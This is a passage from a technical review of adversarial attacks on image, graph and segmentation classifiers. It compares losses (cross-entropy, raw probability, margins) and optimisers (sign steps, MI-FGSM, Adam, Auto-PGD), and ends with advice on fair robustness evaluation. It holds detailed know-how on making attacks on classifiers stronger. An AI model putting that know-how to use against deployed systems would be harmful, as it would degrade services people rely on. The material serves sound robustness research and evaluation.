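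The gap between the cross-entropy and raw-probability losses is also limited at first, because with K classes a predicted label's probability can't start below 1/K. Cross-entropy gives a node with 90% confidence only 1.1 times as much weight as the raw probability does.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, give a two-class example of an attack that tends to keep targeting a node after flipping its prediction. Removing one edge lowers the probability of the predicted label from 0.7 to 0.2 on one node and leaves it at 0.6 on another. The first prediction has flipped, so the attacker should turn to the second node. But the cross-entropy derivative is 0.8 on the first node and 0.4 on the second, so the attack tends to continue with the first. Each further change lowers that node's probability and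 increases its derivative. If the loss is the raw probability instead, the derivatives are 0.16 and 0.24, which favours the second node.

Their attack, GraD, uses the raw-probability loss with predicted labels. They describe its gradients as independent of the node's confidence, which isn't quite right. Removing the logarithm removes the factor 1/p, but the derivative p(1 − p) still depends on p. They themselves note that nodes with intermediate confidence produce the largest gradients. This dependence is useful because it directs the attack towards nodes whose predictions it can still flip.

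GraD and Metattack use the same substitute architecture and both change one edge at a time, so they differ mainly in their loss. In the comparison by Liu, Luo and colleagues, GraD left fewer nodes with very low or very high confidence in their original label, as one would expect if it spread the budget more widely. It also lowered accuracy more than Metattack did on all four networks. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later with GraD's published code, most of this advantage disappeared. The table shows the GCN's accuracy with 5% of edges changed.

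| Network | Cross-entropy, 2023 test | Raw probability, 2023 test | Cross-entropy, 2024 test | Raw probability, 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.8% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| Cora-ML | 76.2% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| CiteSeer | 60.4% | 55.8% | 65.9% | 66.4% |
| PolBlogs | 75.8% | 69.5% | 76.6% | 75.1% |

In 2024, GraD's results on Cora and CiteSeer had a standard deviation of at least 2 points across runs, much larger than its average difference from Metattack. The later test left out nodes not connected to the main part of the graph. This probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because GraD led by 3 to 4 points when Liu, Luo and colleagues also left them out. The argument against the logarithm is sound, but how much an attacker gains by dropping it is uncertain.

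Yoon and colleagues provide better support for the broader claim that cross-entropy works poorly under a shared budget. They ran PGD with cross-entropy and with a loss based on the logit margin. On the three citation networks, cross-entropy barely changed accuracy, while the margin loss lowered it by 3.0 to 3.6 points. But when Geisler and colleagues used PGD, cross-entropy was slightly stronger than the logit margin. They kept the victim's weights fixed, whereas Yoon and colleagues trained the victim on the altered graph, so the best loss may depend on whether the attack happens before or after training.

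The delayed waste may also help explain how Metattack's results change with the budget. Zügner and Günnemann compared predicted and true labels at budgets of 1% and 10%, as well as the 5% covered in the second section. They ranked the attacks by damage, averaging over three networks and three types of classifier, with lower ranks meaning more damage.

| Share of edges changed | Predicted labels | True labels |
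|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

With a 10% budget, attacks using true labels caused more errors than attacks using predicted labels in all nine combinations of network and classifier. Cross-entropy with true labels may initially waste changes on nodes that are already misclassified, which matters less as the budget grows. Cross-entropy with predicted labels may start efficiently but waste more changes as flipped nodes accumulate. This explanation is tentative because the differences at 1% are small and often within the margin of error.

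### Flips that repair an error

An attacker who uses predicted labels gains fewer errors per flip by concentrating on nodes near the boundary, because the predictions that are easiest to flip are also the most likely to be wrong already. With two classes, flipping a wrong prediction corrects it. If the model is calibrated, flipping a prediction with 55% confidence therefore adds 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 errors on average, while flipping one with 98% confidence adds 0.96. An attacker with true labels can target only correct predictions, so each flip adds one error.

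Confident predictions usually take more edge changes to flip, but an attacker can only change whole edges. In the two-layer GCN that Geisler and colleagues examined on Cora-ML, changing a single edge was enough to flip each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins. Among nodes that each need one edge change, an attacker with predicted labels should start with the most confident, whereas attacks that use the tanh margin or the raw probability favour the least confident.

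When there are more classes, changing a wrong prediction is less likely to make it correct. The tests of GraD compared predictions with the true labels, so their results already account for any errors the attack corrected. Even so, a loss that performs better than others when the attacker has true labels may have a smaller advantage when the attacker has only predicted labels.

### Changes that cluster around labelled nodes

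Metattack also distributes its budget unevenly, for a reason unrelated to the logarithm. Yoon and colleagues counted its edge changes on CiteSeer, where 10% of the nodes had labels. Of about 183 changes, 178 were between a labelled node and an unlabelled one, and on average fewer than one was between two unlabelled nodes. GraD's changes followed almost the same pattern. PGD, which doesn't differentiate through training, made about two-thirds of its changes between unlabelled nodes.

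The cause is the substitute's training, which uses only the labelled nodes. An edge near one of these nodes can alter the weights the substitute learns, so that edge gets a large gradient. When Yoon and colleagues removed training from the calculation, the changes spread out more evenly, but the attack became much weaker.

The paper's own attack, Metacon, instead adds a contrastive loss on the unlabelled nodes to the substitute's training. It still selects edges using cross-entropy with predicted labels. With 5% of edges changed, the better of two versions lowered the GCN's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points more than Metattack did. The improvement is modest, but it shows that a contrastive loss can help when used alongside predicted labels, though it worked poorly as a replacement for them.

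Clustering the changes around labelled nodes also makes the attack easier to counter. Zhan and Pei trained a GCN on a version of Cora in which Metattack had changed 20% of the edges, and its accuracy was 55.9%. When they trained it instead on the labelled nodes they had reserved for validation, accuracy rose to 80.5%, because the attack had mainly damaged what the network could learn from the original training nodes.

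### Averaging over models or random draws

The same question of weighting arises when several models classify a single input. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, attacked an ensemble, a group of networks whose probabilities are averaged to make one prediction. They averaged the probabilities first and then computed the cross-entropy loss. An attacker could instead compute the loss for each network and average the losses. With three networks, the gradients of the two averages are:

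- log of the mean probability: (∇p₁ + ∇p₂ + ∇p₃) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)
- mean of the log probabilities: (∇p₁/p₁ + ∇p₂/p₂ + ∇p₃/p₃) / 3

The first has the same direction as the raw-probability gradient, because all three terms are divided by the same number. The second gives more weight to networks in which the label's probability is already low.

Suppose the probabilities are again 0.05, 0.55 and 0.98, but now come from three networks classifying the same image. With two classes, the ensemble still predicts the label, because the mean is 0.53. Lowering the first probability to zero would leave the mean at 0.51, but lowering the second from 0.55 to 0.40 would bring it to 0.48 and flip the prediction. An attack that lowers the log of the mean directs most of its effort at the second network, whereas one that lowers the mean of the logs directs most of it at the first.

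Grefenstette and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training. Attacking and training the whole ensemble as one model made it more robust than combining networks that were adversarially trained separately.

Stochastic neural networks, which make random choices each time they process an input, raise the same issue. They typically average their outputs over several random draws. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that the gradient of the loss on the average output equals the average of the gradients from each draw only if the loss is linear. A margin against a fixed rival class is linear, but cross-entropy isn't. The raw probability is also linear if the network averages probabilities.

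An attacker who uses cross-entropy should average the outputs before taking the logarithm. Otherwise, draws in which the label already has a low probability get too much weight. More draws make the attack stronger, but Däubener and Fischer show that they can't completely remove the effect of randomness, because the network makes new draws when it classifies the altered input.

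## How the optimiser changes the result

At each step of an attack, the optimiser uses the gradient of the loss to change the pixels. On a single input, the gradients of cross-entropy and the raw probability differ only by the factor 1/p, where p is the label's probability. Whether the two losses produce different attacks therefore depends on how the optimiser handles that factor.

### From a gradient to a step

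Let gₜ be the gradient at step t. The simplest optimiser adds a fixed multiple of it to the image:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + αgₜ).

A plain gradient step is proportional to the gradient, so a step on cross-entropy moves the image 1/p times as far as a step on the raw probability p. Sign steps and normalised steps cancel any positive factor in the gradient, even one that changes from step to step.

Momentum adds earlier gradients to the current one, which makes the attack change direction less often. A simple version keeps a running total, mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + gₜ, with μ between 0 and 1, and moves along the sign of mₜ. Multiplying every gradient by the same positive number doesn't affect that sign. But 1/p varies between steps, so it changes the relative weight of each gradient in the total and can reverse the sign. MI-FGSM, the momentum attack that won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest, avoids this by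 dividing each gradient by the sum of its components' absolute values before adding it to the total.

Adam, a common optimiser for training networks, keeps two running averages for each pixel:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Adam corrects mₜ and vₜ for having started at zero and then moves the pixel by α·mₜ / (√vₜ + δ), where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A constant factor in the gradients cancels because it appears in both mₜ and √vₜ, but a factor that changes between steps doesn't. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, replaces vₜ with the largest value it has reached so far.

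| Optimiser | Effect of a constant factor | Effect of a changing factor, such as 1/p | Can p and log p give different attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | changes step length | changes step length | yes |
| Sign or normalised steps | none | none | no |
| Sign of summed gradients | none | reweights past gradients | yes |
| MI-FGSM | none | none | no |
| Adam, AMSGrad | none, apart from δ | reweights past gradients | yes |
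| Auto-PGD | none | none | no |

Auto-PGD is grouped with the sign steps because its momentum combines past changes to the image, not past gradients. The last column assumes exact arithmetic and a separate perturbation for each input. Rounding, which Yu and colleagues analysed, can reduce the gradient to zero under any optimiser.

Some attacks use no gradient. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) covers one of them, SimBA, which needs only the model's output probabilities. SimBA keeps a trial change if it lowers the label's raw probability, so using the logarithm of that probability instead would not alter any of its decisions.

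### Three steps from 0.9 to 0.1

Suppose an attack on a two-class model passes through three images, at which the label's probability is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Raising one pixel lowers the label's lead over the other class at the first two images and increases it by the same amount at the third. The derivatives from the single-input case, 1 − p for cross-entropy and p(1 − p) for the raw probability, give the pixel gradients of 0.10, 0.50 and −0.90 for cross-entropy, and 0.09, 0.25 and −0.09 for the raw probability.

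The table shows the resulting change to the pixel as a multiple of α when μ = 0.9, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and the other pixels' effects on the lead stay the same size.

| Optimiser and loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| Plain, raw probability | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Sign, either loss | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| MI-FGSM, either loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
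| Adam, cross-entropy | 1 | 0.86 | −0.23 |
| Adam, raw probability | 1 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

With plain steps, the two losses always move the pixel in the same direction, but the cross-entropy step is 1.1 times as long as the raw-probability step at the first image and 10 times as long at the third. Because this ratio varies, no single α for the raw probability can make the step lengths match at every image.

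With Adam, the third step using cross-entropy goes in the opposite direction to the third step using raw probability, because the latest cross-entropy gradient is large enough to outweigh the earlier ones and the latest raw-probability gradient is not. Multiplying all three cross-entropy gradients by 1,000 would leave Adam's steps unchanged.

Using the same three images for both losses isolates the effect of the optimiser. In a real attack, Adam would take the same first step for both losses, and the paths would separate from the second step. Neither loss is clearly better here, because cross-entropy responds faster when the gradient changes, which helps if the change lasts and hurts if it is a brief fluctuation. In a targeted attack p rises, so the logarithm gives more weight to early gradients instead of late ones.

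Carlini and Wagner ran into a scaling problem when they combined plain probabilities with a penalty on distance. Adam doesn't solve this problem, because it rescales the sum of the two terms without changing the balance between them.

### Step sizes that shrink

Sign steps of a fixed size can overshoot. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel has moved by 3 units, and each step moves it by 2. The pixel goes from 0 to 2, then to 4, then back to 2, and never reaches 3. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain this by writing the sign of a gradient g as g/|g|. A sign step of size α is then an ordinary gradient step with the multiplier α/|g|, which grows as the gradient shrinks near the peak.

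The overshoot affects only pixels whose best value lies inside the perturbation budget. If the loss keeps rising up to the limit, the projection holds the pixel there and the fixed step does no harm.

Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to take a pixel from one limit of the budget to the other. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. In a 100-step run, it may halve the step size at checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so it searches widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. In the example above, one halving would let the pixel reach 3.

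Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) at an equal number of steps. The middle columns below give average robust accuracy over 43 networks, with the PGD results taken from the version that was most often the strongest.

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD | Networks where Auto-PGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% | 32 |
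| Logit margin | 50.4% | 49.5% | 37 |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% | 35 |

Switching from PGD to Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while switching from cross-entropy to either margin loss lowered it by more than 4 points. PGD beat Auto-PGD mainly on defences that obscure the gradient, where PGD did best with the extreme step size of 2ε.

On the 29 leaderboard networks that Xie and colleagues tested, the optimiser mattered even less. Auto-PGD improved on PGD by at most 0.4 points with cross-entropy and 0.3 with the probability margin. The earlier set of 43 networks included several broken defences, where a poor step size probably weakens the attack more.

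Rescaled cross-entropy, which scales the label's lead to 1 at every step, was an exception. With this loss, Auto-PGD was weaker than PGD on all ten CIFAR-10 networks, by up to 1.5 points, and almost equal to it on the ImageNet networks. This may be because Auto-PGD measures progress by comparing loss values, and the rescaling makes these values misleading. For example, if a label leads two other classes by 2 and 4, the rescaled loss is 0.41. If the attack then cuts the smaller lead to 1, the loss falls to 0.33, so Auto-PGD would treat this useful step as a failure.

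### Decaying steps and transfer

Tao and colleagues studied shrinking steps as a way to make an attack computed on one network also fool others. They attacked ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and tested the altered images on Inception V3. With basic sign steps, the success rate peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% after 20.

They attribute the fall to unstable steps. But the same kind of attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.7% of images after ten steps, so instability hardly hindered it there. A longer run should also overshoot less, because the standard step size in these attacks is the budget divided by the number of steps. Longer runs may instead tailor the perturbation to ResNet-50's weaknesses.

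Their remedy stops each pixel's multiplier from growing. In MI-FGSM, the multiplier for a pixel with momentum m is α/|m|. The new method uses the smallest value that 1/|m| has reached so far, capped at 1. Once this value is below 1, a pixel whose momentum falls to half its peak moves half as far as it did at the peak. Because the method keeps MI-FGSM's normalised gradients, the raw probability and its logarithm would still give the same attack.

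The table shows success rates after ten steps, for images computed on ResNet-50.

| Network tested | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with decaying steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.1% | 60.3% |
| Inception V3 | 36.3% | 41.3% |
| ViT-B | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| PiT-B | 23.1% | 23.3% |

The gains were larger on convolutional networks than on the transformers ViT-B and PiT-B. Adding decaying steps to MEF, a stronger transfer attack, reduced its success rate on ViT-B from 65.3% to 58.7%. Tao and colleagues searched for the best overall multiplier for their method, between two and four times the standard one, but ran the other attacks with their usual settings, so some of the gain may come from longer steps.

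They prove that their method converges at the best possible rate, but only for a concave loss and a multiplier that shrinks with the square root of the step number. In the experiments, they kept the multiplier constant. The results also can't show whether decaying steps find more errors on the network under attack, because success on ResNet-50 was already at 100%. The Auto-PGD comparisons are better evidence on that.

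### Adam against sign steps

Researchers disagree about whether Adam makes attacks stronger. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size. Sign steps were sometimes more efficient, for example on networks with sigmoid units, whose output flattens out for large inputs. The common combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step size of about ε/10 was not the best choice on any network they had tested over the previous year.

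*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) likewise reports that Adam was consistently stronger than sign steps. Its untargeted attack ran from 20 random starts, with a step size of 0.1 for the first 100 steps, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The smaller steps helped most where the gradient was obscured.

Neither paper gives figures that isolate Adam's contribution. The step size of 0.1 is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, so many pixels would reach the limit of their allowed change in one step, much as they would with large sign steps. The later reductions in step size resemble Auto-PGD's halving. The step-size schedule may therefore explain some of the advantage.

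Gowal and colleagues show how much careful tuning can strengthen PGD. Their main attack makes a separate targeted run for each wrong class. It left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 44.03% accuracy and the TRADES network with 53.07%. AutoAttack later gave almost the same results, 44.04% and 53.08%.

Xie and colleagues found the opposite about Adam. They ran eight attacks for 100 steps against three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks, once with sign steps and once with Adam. They write that Adam brought no significant improvement, but in their results it was weaker than sign steps in all 48 comparisons, by 0.6 to 6.5 points. The table gives robust accuracy for two of the networks, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

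| Attack | CIFAR-10, sign | CIFAR-10, Adam | ImageNet, sign | ImageNet, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.7% | 72.3% | 55.3% | 57.4% |
| DLR | 68.7% | 69.9% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
| Logit margin | 68.6% | 69.7% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Probability margin | 68.5% | 69.5% | 53.6% | 54.7% |
| Rescaled cross-entropy | 68.0% | 69.1% | 53.2% | 55.7% |
| Probability margin, two stages | 67.7% | 71.9% | 52.8% | 55.1% |

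The best loss depended partly on the optimiser. With sign steps, the two-stage attack was the strongest of these on both networks. With Adam, it was weaker than the single-stage probability margin on all six networks, although the paper says it remained superior. Rescaled cross-entropy beat the single-stage probability margin on the three ImageNet networks with sign steps but lost to it with Adam.

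The rescaling may explain that second reversal. With two classes, the gradient of rescaled cross-entropy is inversely proportional to the label's lead, so reducing the lead from 2 to 0.1 makes the gradient 20 times larger. Sign steps discard this factor, but in Adam a burst of large gradients raises vₜ and shortens later steps.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. For Adam, Xie and colleagues wrote the perturbation as ε·tanh(w) and adjusted w with an initial learning rate of 0.05. If w starts at zero and changes by about 0.05 per step, a pixel's perturbation takes about 20 steps to reach 76% of its limit, ε. With sign steps, the two-stage attack begins each stage with a step of 2ε, which can move the perturbation from one limit to the other. Xie and colleagues report only one learning rate for Adam, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

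These results don't show that either optimiser is better in general. The results favouring Adam come from researchers who tuned its step size and reduced it during the attack, while the results against it come from one untuned setting.

### Projected Adam in image segmentation

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) attacked models that classify every pixel of an image. They used projected Adam, which takes AMSGrad steps and projects the perturbation back into the budget after each one. They compared it with several existing attacks, including a set based on Auto-PGD.

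The table covers three versions of a network that labels street scenes. The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over classes and images, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Before any attack, the three networks scored 51.2%, 33.4% and 32.7%. The two robust networks were trained only on attacked images, one using PGD and the other using SegPGD, a version of PGD for segmentation.

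| Loss | Optimiser, steps | Ordinary network | Trained with PGD | Trained with SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | projected Adam, 200 | 1.4% | 20.7% | 23.1% |
| Cosine similarity | projected Adam, 200 | 0.0% | 22.6% | 25.4% |
| Balanced cross-entropy | Auto-PGD variant, 300 | 1.7% | 17.7% | 25.5% |
| Masked cross-entropy | Auto-PGD variant, 300 | 1.5% | 18.1% | 26.2% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Auto-PGD variant, 300 | 0.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
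| Best of ten attacks for each image | various | 0.0% | 15.9% | 21.8% |

Neither optimiser was better in every case. Halmosi and colleagues say that the Auto-PGD attacks tend to be better against more robust models, but on the SegPGD-trained network the strongest single attack was projected Adam with cross-entropy, which also took a third fewer steps. On both robust networks, choosing the best attack for each image gave a lower score than any single attack, so different attacks succeeded on different images.

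No two attacks in this comparison differ only in their optimiser. The Auto-PGD variant also starts with a larger budget and shrinks it in stages, and its losses weight the pixels differently. The two projected Adam attacks differ only in their loss. Cosine similarity worked better against the ordinary network and cross-entropy against both robust ones, so the better loss depended on how the network had been trained.

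Halmosi and colleagues did not test the raw probability. Even with sign steps, it would generally have produced a different attack from cross-entropy, because all the pixels' predictions share one perturbation.

### Target, loss and optimiser together

No published experiment appears to vary the target, the optimiser, and the choice between raw probability and its logarithm together. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It splits well-known attacks into components and recombines them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The components are four losses, three ways of weighting the pixels, three distance measures and four optimisers, with or without a random start and with or without a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid.

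The researchers tested the attacks on seven datasets, with both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each amount of perturbation, they recorded the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved, then ranked every attack by how far it fell short of this combined best. The ranking depended heavily on the dataset, the distance measure and whether the network was robust. The advantage of a particular loss or optimiser also depended on the other attack components it was paired with.

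The four losses were cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's loss, DLR and the label's own logit. Adding the raw probability p as a fifth would have revealed little, because the design takes the sign of the gradient or normalises it before passing it to the optimiser. This removes the factor 1/p by which the gradients of log p and p differ, so on a single input even Adam would follow the same path with either loss. The study did not vary the choice between true and predicted labels.

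Geisler and colleagues found that masked cross-entropy worked well in a greedy graph attack but much less well in PGD, so the effect of the loss depended on the optimiser. The effect of the target can also depend on the optimiser. Kurakin and colleagues found label leaking in single-step attacks but not in attacks with many steps.

Xie and colleagues tried several losses with predicted labels on 10,000 web images. Against Swin-L, an ImageNet network, the share of unchanged predictions was 20.7% with cross-entropy, 19.1% with the logit margin, 17.4% with the probability margin and 16.7% with rescaled cross-entropy. The losses ranked in the same order on ImageNet images with true labels. This suggests the ranking does not depend much on the target, but the images and the definition of success also differed between the two tests.

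For separate inputs under sign steps, normalised steps or Auto-PGD, using p or log p as the loss gives the same attack apart from rounding, so the two losses don't need to be compared. The two targets, true and predicted labels, still need to be compared under each optimiser on a full, unfiltered test set. With plain steps or Adam, all four combinations of target and loss still need to be measured.

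Once an attack has pushed p down to 0.01, the derivative of the raw probability is about 0.01 and that of its logarithm is 0.99. In Adam, vₜ still reflects the larger gradients from earlier steps, so an attack that uses the raw probability should start changing the image more slowly soon after it crosses the boundary. With a predicted label, this would leave both new errors and accidental repairs closer to the boundary, where noise or a defence could more easily undo them. The net effect could be to raise or lower accuracy.

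The word "oracle" can mislead readers looking for such experiments, because *Opportunistic Target Selection* uses it for the class that an untargeted attack eventually reaches, not for the true label.

### Making a fair comparison

Attacks being compared should have the same total number of gradient evaluations across all restarts and targets. An attack with nine targets and 100 steps per target uses 900 evaluations, so comparing it with a single 100-step run provides little evidence about its loss or optimiser. Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack improved on the original evaluation for all but one of 49 networks. The original evaluation of that one network used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradient evaluations per image.

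The step size needs separate tuning for each combination of loss and optimiser, preferably on images not used in the final test. This matters most with plain gradient steps, where a step size that suits cross-entropy can be far too small for the raw probability. Gowal and colleagues recommend tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with a single restart, then adding as many restarts as the computing budget allows.

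Restarts help because an attack can move towards a class that cannot overtake the label within the perturbation budget. In an example from Gowal and colleagues with one pixel and three classes, one rival class scores higher than the label at one end of the budget. The other rival's score gets closer to the label's towards the opposite end but never exceeds it. With the margin loss, half of all random starts lead to the wrong end, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time, while targeting each rival once always succeeds. In a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers, two random restarts found an adversarial example 96.2% of the time when one existed, and targeting each rival always found one.

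But restarts can weaken an attack if each run is too short. When Xie and colleagues divided the 100 steps of their two-stage attack into five runs of 20, robust accuracy was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher than with a single run.

Restarts also affect how an evaluator should score an attack that uses predicted labels. Evaluators usually count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every run. Suppose each of five independent runs has a 30% chance of repairing a misclassified image. All five would repair it only 0.24% of the time, so this rule would hide almost every repair. An attacker without the true label has to submit one image and can't tell which runs produced an error. To measure that attacker's results, the evaluator should choose one run by a rule that doesn't use the true label, such as the highest loss, and score only that image.
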